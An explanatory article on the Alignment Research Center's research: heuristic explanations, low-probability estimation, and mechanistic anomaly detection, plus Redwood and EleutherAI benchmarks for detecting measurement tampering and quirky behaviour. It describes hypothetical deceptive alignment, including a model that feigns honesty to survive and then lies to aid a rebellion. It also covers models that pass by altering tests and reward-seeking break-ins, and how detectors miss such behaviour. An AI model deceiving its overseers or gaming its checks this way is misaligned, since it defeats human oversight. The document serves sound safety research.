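# The Alignment Research Center's heuristic explanations and its work without frontier models

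## ARC's aim and three uses of a frontier model in research

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California. It works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Its researchers try to predict how a neural network (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) will behave by reasoning from its weights, the numbers stored inside it. Researchers usually learn how a network behaves by running it many times. ARC wants a method that also covers behaviour nobody has seen yet, and has worked towards one through theory and by studying networks with random weights and very small trained networks. It has seldom experimented on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time.

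The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects that today's training methods, scaled up to large enough computers and datasets, would produce severely misaligned models, which might manipulate or deceive people in pursuit of goals their developers never intended. Developers might adapt before anything terrible happened, but ARC would prefer to have methods for dealing with the problem ready beforehand. It is currently trying to develop them by producing formal explanations of why a network behaves as it does.

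### People and projects, 2021 to 2026

Paul Christiano founded ARC. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it towards the ones they prefer. He announced ARC on 27 April 2021 in *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021). He had left OpenAI at the end of January and was, for the moment, ARC's only member, "focusing on theoretical research" (Christiano, 2021). ARC's work was therefore theoretical from the start, when it had no staff to run large experiments.

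Christiano later worked for the US government as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He returned to ARC as executive director in the summer of 2026, and Jacob Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. In September 2026, ARC listed five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. Christiano was still head of ARC in mid-November, when Patel interviewed him for a podcast (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

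In September 2026, Christiano joined the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI and the committee that oversees safety there (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). Neither he nor the non-profit mentioned any access for ARC to OpenAI's models when announcing the appointment.

In December 2021, ARC published a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when its training rewards what looks right to people. In late 2022, it published a paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which set out the problem of defining heuristic explanations, and a group of blog posts on detecting outputs that arise for unusual internal reasons. ARC was also building a team that tested other companies' models. That team later became a separate organisation, METR, according to METR's profile page *Paul Christiano*.

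In 2024 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published several theoretical pieces and one experimental study, of rare outputs in small language models. Hilton organized all of this work that year in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* and noted that ARC had dropped most of the approaches in its 2021 report. In 2025 ARC narrowed its goal to estimating a network's average output at least as well as one can by running it on random inputs. In 2026 it released AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained networks, and started a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve on ARC's estimates for random networks.

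### Weights, activations and sampling

A neural network is a long calculation. An input, such as a sentence or an image, enters as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies those numbers by other numbers, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function, for instance one that replaces every negative value with zero. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's output.

The network's *weights* are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. Its *activations* are the intermediate results, which it computes again for each input. A person who uses a chatbot through a website sees neither. Someone who has the weights can compute every activation for any input, but that doesn't mean they understand the weights, since a large model has billions or trillions of them.

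*Sampling* is the standard way to estimate how often a network does something, such as give a false answer, over a large population of inputs. Researchers draw inputs at random, run the network on each, and average the results. This works on any network, regardless of its internal structure, because a large random sample is very likely to resemble the population. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many runs. When each output is either 0 or 1, telling an average of 0.49 from one of 0.50 takes about 10,000 runs.

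For rare events the price becomes absurd. Eric Neyman gives an illustration in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025). Imagine an automatic detector that labels a model's output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds once in a million inputs, and the three are statistically independent, meaning that the presence of one makes the others no more or less likely. The chance of all three together is then

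10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Finding this out by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew that the three conditions were independent could estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

The example is deliberately simple, and it still uses sampling to estimate the three small probabilities. Knowledge of the structure justifies multiplying them, but only if that knowledge is correct. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

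### Inferring from samples and deducing from structure

ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* when it follows from the network's structure and is deduced from some reason why the output is what it is. With sampling, we run the network on some inputs and infer that it probably does much the same on the rest.

Neyman makes the difference vivid with a deliberately extreme case. Take a network whose input is a string of *n* bits (zeros and ones), so that there are 2ⁿ possible inputs. A crude first analysis of its structure suggests that its average output is 0. Somebody then runs it on a hundred inputs, and it outputs 1 every time. A sampling-based estimator answers that the average is 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation to go on answers

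100 / 2ⁿ.

It uses the true values of the hundred known outputs and keeps the first analysis's average of 0 for all the other inputs. The answer is about 0.1 for ten-bit inputs, which have 1,024 possibilities, and about 8 × 10⁻²⁹, effectively zero, for hundred-bit inputs.

Most people would trust sampling here, and they would be right if the network does output 1 on every input. Neyman accepts this. He claims that a network that always outputs 1 must do so for some reason, that the reason can be stated briefly, and that the estimator may answer 1 only once someone has given it that statement. Without an explanation, a mechanistic estimator can therefore be far worse than sampling. The approach depends on whether good explanations exist and whether anyone can find them.

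Another of his cases shows how an explanation can reduce the number of runs an estimator needs. A circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1, and its true average is 0.49. The explanation is that only the first ten bits affect the output. The estimator can therefore run the circuit once for each of the 1,024 settings of those bits, because each run gives the output for every input that shares that setting. This yields the exact average with about a tenth of the runs that sampling needs just to detect that the average isn't 0.50. A mechanistic estimator may therefore run the network, as long as it doesn't assume the runs are typical without a structural reason.

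ARC's researchers admit that they have no formal definition of "mechanistic". In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer, who speaks for himself and not for the organisation, gives the working rule that researchers should never assume unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour they have observed. The rule covers parts of a network as well as the whole. If two neurons (single units of the network) rise and fall together on a hundred samples, one still can't assume that they do so in general.

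In Winer's own example, from number theory, each whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average score of all the numbers up to 2³⁰, roughly a billion. A sampler scores *m* of them and divides the sum by *m*. The mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that the scores average zero and are unrelated. It may score the same *m* numbers, even a random selection, but it divides the sum by 2³⁰, because on that presumption each score is evidence about one number only. Winer concedes that such an estimator could perform terribly if the presumption were false. He would then expect there to be an argument showing why it is false, which the estimator could use to correct itself.

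ARC accepts this handicap because it has in mind a model that training has shaped to look good, and that may behave well on the inputs people test and badly on others. For such a model, the assumption that tested inputs are typical fails. Sampling still works well for a network that nothing has pushed to produce misleading test results, and there the only advantages mechanistic estimates can offer are greater accuracy or lower compute use.

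### Heuristic explanations and two things to do with them

A *heuristic explanation*, or heuristic argument, is a formal but unproven account of why a computation behaves as it does. It yields a numerical estimate, and anyone can revise it by pointing out structure it missed. A typical step is to treat two quantities as independent until someone shows a connection between them, as in the prime-factor example. Despite the name, ARC doesn't expect people to read these explanations. Neyman allows that one could be as large as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people; an algorithm would read it and compute the estimate. Most other research on the insides of neural networks aims to help people understand them, usually only in part.

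*Low-probability estimation* means estimating how often a model produces an output too rare to turn up in any feasible number of samples. An AI system that would do something catastrophic once in a trillion conversations could pass every test its developer can run and still do it after release. A heuristic explanation is supposed to make it possible to estimate the rate without first seeing an example. If the explanation describes how the model's parts combine to produce the bad output, the developer can calculate the rate from those parts, as with the three conditions above. The developer could then train the model to lower the calculated rate.

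*Mechanistic anomaly detection* means flagging inputs on which a model produces good-looking output for a different internal reason than it did in training. Suppose a model learned to write programs that pass their tests because the programs work, but later it passes by altering the tests. The test results look the same either way. With a heuristic explanation of why the model did well during training, one could check whether that explanation also accounts for the new success, and flag the input if it doesn't. This application is much less developed than the other; according to Winer, it was "mostly on the back burner" in 2026.

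Both applications are ultimately meant for powerful models. Winer hopes researchers will watch a powerful AI system during training, record structure as it forms in the weights, turn that record into advice for a mechanistic estimator, and train the system against the resulting estimate of catastrophic behaviour. ARC does its research without frontier models today, but using its intended product would require closer access to one than most outside researchers have ever had.

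### Three ways a frontier model can enter research

"Working with frontier models" can mean several things, and they require very different kinds of access.

A researcher can test a model from outside by giving it tasks and recording what it does, often with only ordinary customer access. ARC's evaluations team did this kind of testing. It examined GPT-4 before becoming a separate organisation, METR.

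A researcher can also study a model's internals, meaning its weights, its activations and perhaps the record of how the weights changed in training. Companies rarely release these for their best models, so an outsider needs the owner's cooperation or has to settle for a model with public weights. ARC's theory is about internals, and a mechanistic estimate starts from the weights, so a frontier-scale experiment on heuristic explanations would have to study the model's internals.

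A frontier model can also be an assistant that proves lemmas, writes code or searches the literature while the object of study is something else, possibly a network with a few hundred weights. ARC uses models this way. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, a Romanian retelling of a New York Times feature from November 2026, describes an example in detail. Winer had spent months testing an idea on networks much smaller than real AI models, and was stuck on a conjecture he couldn't prove. He asked ChatGPT to state it precisely, and 77 seconds later had two pages of research-level mathematics. When he asked for a proof or a refutation, the model called the claim plausible and added pages of unfinished argument. Winer told it to try harder. It worked for more than two hours, while he took up another problem and directed eight AI agents doing research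 for him. This is one reporter's account of one researcher. It shows that ARC doesn't bar frontier models from its work, but not how much the model helped.

ARC uses frontier models as assistants, and it once tested them from outside, through a team that has since left. Its work on heuristic explanations has not included studying a frontier model's internals. The one experiment on language models in Hilton's 2024 survey of ARC's research used small models, and the projects of 2025 and 2026 concentrated on random networks and tiny trained networks.

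ARC's statements of its mission, method and agenda include no policy against experiments with frontier models. Readers can infer its pattern of working without them from what it chose to study. ARC does state a preference for theory, based on worst-case reasoning. It rejects a method once anyone can describe a plausible way for it to fail, so it discards most candidates without building them. But it also expects its long-term work to include experiments and collaborations with industry laboratories. It plans to stay with theoretical problems until it grows more pessimistic about solving them or until "ARC grows enough to branch out into other areas". The second condition suggests that limited staff, as well as conviction, contributed to the pattern.

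## The reasons ARC gives for putting theory before experiments on large models

ARC's preference for theory goes back to a research method that Christiano described in *My research methodology* (2021). He wanted to prevent what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most techniques for preventing this depend on facts nobody knows in advance about what neural networks learn, how they behave on unfamiliar inputs, and how both change as networks grow. Christiano looked for a training method that would work whatever those facts turned out to be. It also had to be competitive, meaning it could cost only a little more than training the same model without safeguards.

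### The argument for starting on paper

Christiano's essay and the report that Christiano, Cotra and Xu published as *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) together contain an argument with four premises:

1. An alignment method should work however capable models become and whatever they learn internally. A method that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards and leave too little time to invent another.
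2. One plausible case in which a method fails is enough to reject it, even if nobody knows how likely the case is.
3. People can often describe such a case much faster than they can build the method and measure how it behaves.
4. Some of the most important failures are hard to produce in current models, because the models are too weak.

ARC states all four premises and concludes that researchers should begin with pen and paper, and start building once a method has survived their attempts to break it. This doesn't imply that experiments on frontier models are not worth doing, and Christiano contradicts that reading in his own writing.

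In practice the work is a game between a "builder" and a "breaker", and one researcher can play both. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes a scenario in which the method might fail and a bad model it could produce there. The builder can argue that the scenario is inconsistent or implausible. If that fails, the builder must repair the method or drop it. Researchers should implement any proposal that survives. If every proposal they can think of fails in the same case, they have at least learned where the difficulty lies.

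### One round, with a diamond and a camera

The report's example is a building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. Its machinery is too complicated for people to operate well, so an AI system operates it. The system contains a predictor, a neural network that takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate samples of predicted footage, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the plan whose predicted footage the model rates highest.

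Some plans would earn high ratings without protecting the diamond. One might let a thief take it while a fake screen in front of the camera shows it still in place. The predictor can forecast this footage correctly only if its calculations reflect the tampering. The network therefore contains the information people need, and the problem is to get it out.

The builder's first proposal is to add a *reporter*, an extra part that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train it on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer. For example, they could let a weak AI run the vault, because its attempts at tampering would be obvious. The builder hopes that a reporter trained to answer truthfully in these cases will also answer truthfully about plans nobody can follow.

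The breaker replies that this training might produce two different reporters. A *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond's location and states that location in words. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer.

| Situation | Where the diamond is | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
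|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | In the room | In the room | In the room |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage perfectly | Gone | Gone | In the room |

The training data can't include the correct answer for the last situation, because people supply the answers and they would get this one wrong. In the other two situations both reporters answer correctly, so they get the same training score. If a person mislabels a case, the human simulator will score higher, since it copies the mistake.

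The breaker can win this round without an experiment, because the way people produce the training data shows that it doesn't distinguish the two reporters. Which reporter a real training run would find is an empirical question, and Christiano and colleagues say the answer isn't obvious. They even find it plausible, at first sight, that the proposal would work, but they reject it because it might not.

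Suppose someone had tried the proposal on a 2021 model and got an honest reporter. That model probably couldn't have planned tampering that people fail to notice, so the experiment would have covered only the first two situations. Even if the model could have done so, the result would have applied only to that model, and a larger one trained in the same way could yield a human simulator. A bad result would have been more informative, because it would have shown that the failure in the breaker's story actually happens.

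The builder next proposes having a person run the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. The operator might exploit a flaw in the camera's software that an observer wouldn't think to check. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would get some of these training cases wrong. The breaker answers with a reporter that imitates a tireless observer, who checks for every flaw a person could think of. This reporter passes the new training but still misses an attack based on physics that people don't know.

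Other repairs penalise reporters that are complicated or slow, on the theory that translating should take less work than simulating a person. The breaker then imagines a predictor so large and so unlike human thinking that translating takes more work. None of the report's proposals works in the worst case, although Christiano and colleagues thought penalties on computing time were promising enough to pursue.

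### Judging what is plausible

The game depends on people's judgement of which failures are plausible. The predictors in the report reason by tidy calculations over linked variables, which no real network does exactly. Christiano and colleagues reply that real networks probably do some similar reasoning, and see no reason why messier reasoning would make honesty easier to train.

The breaker sometimes has to give up a story about how a proposal could fail. In *My research methodology*, Christiano discusses a proposal to search for models of the world that people can understand. He imagined it failing with an AI that predicts everything by simulating individual atoms, but this turned out to be impossible because the AI's own computer is part of the world it would have to simulate. He dropped the story, but then found that a milder version, in which the AI's concepts are simply unfamiliar to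 people, raised the same difficulty.

Computer scientists also test algorithms against worst cases, but they can write theirs down completely, as with a particular graph, whereas nobody can fully describe a world in which an AI misbehaves. Christiano accepts that this is a big difference, but he points to early cryptography, where researchers started with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions. That precedent is encouraging, though ARC's own term "mechanistic" is still defined only informally.

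In 2021 he guessed that there was a 25 to 50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story. For eliciting latent knowledge, he gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. ARC later dropped most of the report's approaches, so the game has so far been more useful for ruling out methods than for finding one.

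### Christiano's case in 2026

When Christiano rejoined ARC, he restated the case for theory in *Returning to ARC* (2026), this time arguing from probabilities. He gives a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that developers can no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over.

He divides most current research into attempts to influence how models generalise from their training, to prevent malicious behaviour, and to detect misalignment. He worries that the methods for influencing generalisation could all fail together, and that the methods for preventing malicious behaviour could too. People could then detect misalignment but would have no good way to respond to it.

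If that happened, the field would need a new approach quickly. Christiano expects it would have months or years to find one, while emergencies took up most people's attention. So he wants researchers to do some of the thinking beforehand. He thinks they can, because advanced AI has been fairly predictable. He wrote down his best guess about it in 2016 and finds that it describes the systems of 2026 well.

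Christiano "wouldn't bet on" the alternative of waiting to see how existing methods fail and designing a fix then. He thinks a smarter model that tries to take over the US government would show nothing conceptually new compared with one that tries to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get a higher reward. On this view, the later failure is a larger version of one that people can already see, and they would learn little from it about prevention.

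ARC's alternative rests on two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. If simulated billiard balls gather on one side of the table, people can eventually work out why and calculate the same result from the dynamics. So far, people haven't managed this for neural networks. Christiano can give GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, random mathematics problems and measure how many it solves, but he can't derive that rate from the way the model works. He thinks it very likely that a derivation exists and that neural networks differ from other computations only in being more complex. Because ARC reasons about the worst case, the bet has to hold for every possible behaviour. ARC acknowledged in 2024 that counterexamples could present obstacles to its approach.

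The other bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians working by hand have found thousands of interesting patterns and reliably explained them. Neural networks acquire far more complex behaviour through gradient descent, which adjusts their weights in small steps to improve a score. Christiano hopes that gradient descent could find the explanations too. Neyman had already stated a similar hope formally for the Alignment Research Center, that every training procedure should have an explaining procedure that takes at most a fixed multiple of the training time. If the two took equally long, explaining a model would double the total running time. Christiano calls this bet by far the riskier of the two and gives it less than even odds.

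He thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. The goals include automatically and efficiently explaining models trained on real-world data, and using the explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. After allowing for the odds of success and for what ARC's work over the next few years would add, he illustrates the expected effect as a fall in that risk from 20% to 19.6%.

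That is 0.4 percentage points, or one fiftieth of the risk. Christiano doesn't show the calculation, and the estimates are his own, for an organisation he runs. They support what he himself calls a gamble. He also thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant probability it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

### Whether the argument rules out large models

Worst-case reasoning is a reason not to rely on a method just because it succeeded on a large model, but experiments on large models can still provide useful evidence. Under the rules of ARC's game, a failure observed in a real model is an excellent counterexample because the builder can't call it implausible. Experiments can also reveal failures that no breaker imagined and measure quantities that theory leaves open. Christiano gives the example of a proof that a safe method costs only a bounded amount more than an unsafe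 one. Developers would still need to know whether it costs 1.01 times as much or 101 times.

He accepted this from the beginning. In 2021 he wanted theoretical and applied work to go on in parallel. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter. Even if theory produced a really good method, he expected the applied work to need far more investment. In 2026 he wrote that building scientific understanding should make up the large majority of alignment research, and that fundamentally new methods deserved "a bit of effort". ARC's concentration on theory would make sense as a division of labour, with other organisations running the experiments on large models, but this is an inference, as neither essay gives it as ARC's reason.

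The premise that current models are too weak is now less convincing. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes AI systems as already fully aware that people are evaluating them, and researchers can now observe some of the behaviour that was hypothetical in the 2021 report. His newer claim, that watching methods fail won't show researchers how to fix them, supports much the same conclusion, but he defends it only briefly. However, if the dangerous models of the future differ from today's mainly in ability, today's models seem a reasonable place to try out fixes. A fix might work on these models and fail on smarter ones, but that is only a reason not to trust the result.

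Christiano's figures leave a 70 to 80% chance that existing methods could, in principle, scale to broadly superhuman AI, but he thinks that AI could well take over even then, because developers implement the methods badly. He counts this among the main arguments against working on a project like ARC, since someone with technical skills could try to reduce that risk instead. A commenter on his post denied that any alignment technique in use has a chance of scaling further. If the commenter is right, the world needs a backup plan much more than it would under Christiano's estimate of 20 to 30%. Both positions are judgements, without measurements that could settle the matter.

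The most practical reason for staying with small networks, which has little to do with worst cases, is that ARC can't yet succeed even on the simplest ones. Christiano said this when a reader asked whether he would focus on frontier models, and added that explaining the tiny AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. ARC wants methods that could apply to frontier models, and it is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does. It seems to follow, though Christiano doesn't say so, that working on a frontier model would add little while the method still fails on networks with a few hundred weights. This reason would weaken once ARC began to succeed on small networks. Results on small networks can give early warning that ARC's bets are wrong, but they can't confirm those bets for a model with a trillion weights.

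### Measurable targets since 2025

In 2021, each round of the game ended with a judgement about whether the breaker's story was plausible. ARC's narrower 2025 goal, to estimate at least as well as sampling does, also gives ARC a numerical measure of progress. Neyman credits this goal with most of the progress ARC made that year.

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, written by an outside physicist who spent two weeks at ARC, contrasts its newer problems with its earlier work on eliciting latent knowledge. The earlier work had made sense to the physicist as philosophy but was hard to translate into experiments on current models. The newer problems were "astonishingly concrete", and researchers argued about them at a whiteboard. Researchers could also make progress on them using toy problems, so the greater concreteness didn't bring ARC any closer to working on frontier models.

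ARC still uses proposal and counterexample in pursuing the new goal. Its *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that every network has a fairly short explanation that lets a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. This is a worst-case claim because it covers all possible weights. Neyman's first wording, in ARC's *Competing with sampling*, has a loophole that he points out himself. The explanation could contain the network's average output, and the estimator could copy it without using any structure. He fixes this by giving the network a second input, a randomly chosen context, and having the estimator estimate the average output in that context. A short explanation generally can't list the answers for all possible contexts, so it has to describe something about how the network produces them.

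ARC is also planning for a possible counterexample without waiting for anyone to find it in a real network. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its output for each input. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying the finished weights would be hopeless. Winer explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC therefore plans to monitor training as well as the finished network.

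ARC's turn to measurable targets has changed its evidence more than its reasoning. Its main measured success, on multilayer perceptrons (plain networks made of successive layers), is an average over random weights. This shows that the estimates are good for typical random networks, but ARC needs them to be good for a particular trained network that may behave deceptively. Winer describes an attempt to connect the two cases. A trained network's weights would be extremely unusual as a random draw, but they might be typical of some more specific process. If the estimator were given advice describing that process, the worst-case problem would become an average-case one.

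In a later comment under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Winer, an ARC researcher, describes how large an explanation might need to be. The explanation can be empty for a random network, but for a structured network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single explanation with roughly a trillion parameters that is good enough to answer random questions about the network. Winer admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He writes that good toy examples on simple models of computation would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

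## Mechanistic anomaly detection: proposed by ARC, tested mostly by others

In the year after its report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), ARC moved almost all its effort to one idea, mechanistic anomaly detection. Christiano described the idea, which he developed with Mark Xu, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* in November 2022.

### Normal and abnormal reasons

ARC returns to the diamond in the vault and the model that predicts the camera footage, this time with several cameras. The method has four steps:

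1. People collect situations in which the diamond appears on camera and they are confident that it is really in the vault.
2. An algorithm finds a mechanistic explanation of why the model so often predicts this footage, using only the weights and the kind of input.
3. When the model predicts a diamond on a new input, the algorithm checks whether that explanation covers the new prediction as well.
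4. If the explanation doesn't cover it, the algorithm flags the input.

The footage is a very specific pattern. Across millions of pixels, the views from different cameras are consistent, and the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next. ARC expects something in the weights to account for so much regularity. The model does predict a stable diamond because developers trained it to match reality, but ARC wants an explanation of how the weights produce that prediction.

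Suppose the model works by simulating physics. The explanation might then be that a diamond is a stable arrangement of atoms, so light reflects off it in the same way in every frame. If a thief takes the diamond and feeds the cameras a fake image, the model still predicts footage of a diamond, but in its simulation the light no longer comes from that arrangement of atoms, so the explanation fails and the algorithm flags the input. The explanation would also fail if the thief swapped in a copy between two frames, even an atom-for-atom copy. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but the swap is a very large disturbance that happens to leave everything looking the same.

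In mathematical terms, let *f*(*x*) measure how good the model's output looks on input *x*, and let E[*f*] be its average over the trusted inputs. For a new input *x*\*, the algorithm has to determine how much of

*f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*]

comes from the mechanisms that make *f* vary on the trusted inputs. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. ARC's version looks for unusual processing, which an ordinary-looking input can also set off, and it should leave a strange input alone if the model handles it in the normal way.

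ARC hoped this would serve the same purpose as an honest reporter. People could reject any plan whose good-looking footage had an abnormal explanation, even if they couldn't work out what was wrong with the plan.

ARC also hoped to catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other goal. It imagines a video predictor whose goal is to maximise paperclips. The model predicts accurately in training because it has concluded that it must do so to survive, but once in use it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviours use the same parts of the model. In training, however, its decision to be honest stays fixed and its predictions vary only with its beliefs about the videos, while during the rebellion they vary with its strategy. If the algorithm can detect this difference, developers can shut the model down and retrain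 it on the flagged case. ARC concedes that this may not be enough if even a brief shutdown would be a catastrophe, or if nobody can judge the flagged case correctly.

### Which reasons count as normal

A good predictor will assign tampering a small probability even in situations people trust, so a full explanation of its predictions will include tampering as one mechanism. To illustrate ARC's approach with invented numbers, suppose three mechanisms make the model predict a safe diamond: nobody tries to steal it (90% of the effect), a guard stops the thief (9.9%), or someone tampers with the cameras (0.1%). People can't tell which mechanisms are bad, but they chose the trusted situations carefully enough to know that bad mechanisms cause less than 0.2% of the effect. Any group of mechanisms that accounts for at least 99.8% could therefore be the complete set of good ones.

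The algorithm judges each new input by the qualifying group that explains the least of the new prediction. If the prediction depends on tampering, the algorithm can choose the group that leaves tampering out. That group still covers 99.9% of the trusted effect but explains none of the new prediction, so the algorithm flags the input. If the prediction depends on the guard, the input passes because every qualifying group includes the guard.

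But if guards had caused only 0.05% of the effect in the trusted situations, a qualifying group could leave them out too. The algorithm would then flag a clever new defence of the diamond just as it flags tampering. ARC considered this a severe problem, because people want powerful AI systems partly for solutions nobody has seen before. Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's Alignment Forum post of the proposal, replied that wanting to do things for unusual reasons was the typical important case.

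ARC's suggested repair uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether nobody comes or a guard stops the thief, the two sensors agree because the diamond is safe. If a thief tampers with both, they agree because of the tampering instead. An algorithm could look for the point where the causal histories of the two readings normally meet, and accept any causal route to the readings that passes through that point. ARC put this refinement aside until it knew more about what its explanations would look like.

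ARC didn't yet have what it considered an adequate notion of "explanation". Its own candidate was heuristic arguments, but it thought causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, might also work. ARC spent about a third of its research on defining explanations and another third on using them to detect anomalies. It also thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for real models would be impossible.

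ARC kept to theory but encouraged others to experiment. It did so because it thought existing models posed hard problems in anomaly detection, though no hard cases of eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano suggested natural test cases in language models. For example, a character in a story may answer a question wrongly because the model lacks the knowledge to answer it, or because the model is portraying the character as not knowing the answer. A good detector should distinguish these two causes.

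### Redwood's test of tampered measurements

Redwood Research turned the vault into a benchmark in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). The researchers generated short Python programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" alter a list that initially contains a diamond object. Each program ends with three measurements: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In a tampered program, the robber might replace the diamond with an equally hard rock, while other code makes the vault report the right shine and description.

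The other three datasets contain stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may deceive its auditor, texts edited according to a list of conditions, and computer programs that may pass their tests without being correct. In each, a language model learns to predict the measurements. A detector must then take the cases in which every measurement looks good and separate those with good outcomes from those with bad ones. It gets correct labels only for a set of easy, trusted examples that contain no successful tampering.

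Roger and colleagues used the smallest model that could predict each dataset's measurements accurately. The models had 350 million parameters for the diamond programs, 1.4 billion for the stories, 7 billion for the edited texts and 2 billion for program correctness. GPT-4, then a frontier model, wrote and labeled the stories but was not the model under study.

They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen good case above a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The baselines were a model fine-tuned (trained further) on only the trusted examples and another fine-tuned to predict measurements on all the examples. One of the better techniques used a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. They trained it to recognise examples whose measurements disagree, often a sign of failed tampering, hoping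 it would also recognise successful tampering.

On the diamond programs, four techniques beat the baselines. The paper is inconsistent about whether they came close to a probe trained on the correct labels. They did according to its summary table, but not according to its discussion of the results. On the stories, the probe for signs of tampering did best but was far from perfect, and it also beat the baselines on the edited texts. On program correctness, no technique beat the baselines.

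Christiano helped create two of the techniques, of which *exclusion fine-tuning* is closer to ARC's reasoning. It assumes that the model first computes whether the diamond is present and then uses the result to predict all the measurements. The training procedure is meant to preserve the link from the diamond to the overall verdict without creating a link from signs of tampering to that verdict. It scored 0.89 on the diamond programs, but a version with half of the procedure missing scored 0.90, and Roger and colleagues concluded that the intended mechanism probably didn't explain the success.

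A stronger model might have improved the result on program correctness. Roger and colleagues attribute most of the poor scores there to the model's weakness at predicting individual test results, for which its AUROC was only 0.77, compared with 0.97 for individual measurements in the diamond programs. But a stronger model could also make this kind of test uninformative, because in some of the datasets one could ask a capable chatbot what really happened. The researchers got the correct labels for the stories this way. The difficult case is one in which the model knows something that people don't, and Roger and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models because they thought that was a better analogy for this case.

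They also did not train any AI system to evade the detectors, as a deceptive model might. The examples of tampering came from templates and prompts.

### Alice, Bob and their successors

EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, built a simpler test. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when "Bob" did. In addition problems, for example, the models were to accept a sum for Bob only if its first digit was one too high. The team trained each of eight base models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve sets of questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models.

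Their detector was fitted using only Alice's easy questions. At every layer of the model, a probe estimated whether the statement was true. The researchers listed these estimates for each question and calculated how the lists normally vary. A new question got a high anomaly score if its list was far from the usual range. They then tested whether the scores separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones.

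They did so with an average AUROC between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. They were almost perfect on most datasets where the model clearly behaved differently for Bob. Mallen and colleagues saw no significant variation between models, although the largest had about thirty times as many parameters as the smallest.

In the original design, all the normal examples contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well just by checking for that name. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced each of the two names with sixteen and tested their detectors on names that hadn't appeared in the trusted examples. They tried one detector on both versions, using the model Mistral 7B. With the extra names, it did better only on modular addition and much worse on many of the other datasets.

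They trained Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B on the new datasets and tried many kinds of detector. The table gives average AUROCs for detectors that used only trusted examples.

| What the detector examined | How it measured strangeness | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Comparison with nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Activations | Distance from the average | 0.82 | 0.74 |
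| Effect of each part on the answer | Comparison with nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Effect of each part on the answer | Distance from the average | 0.83 | 0.64 |

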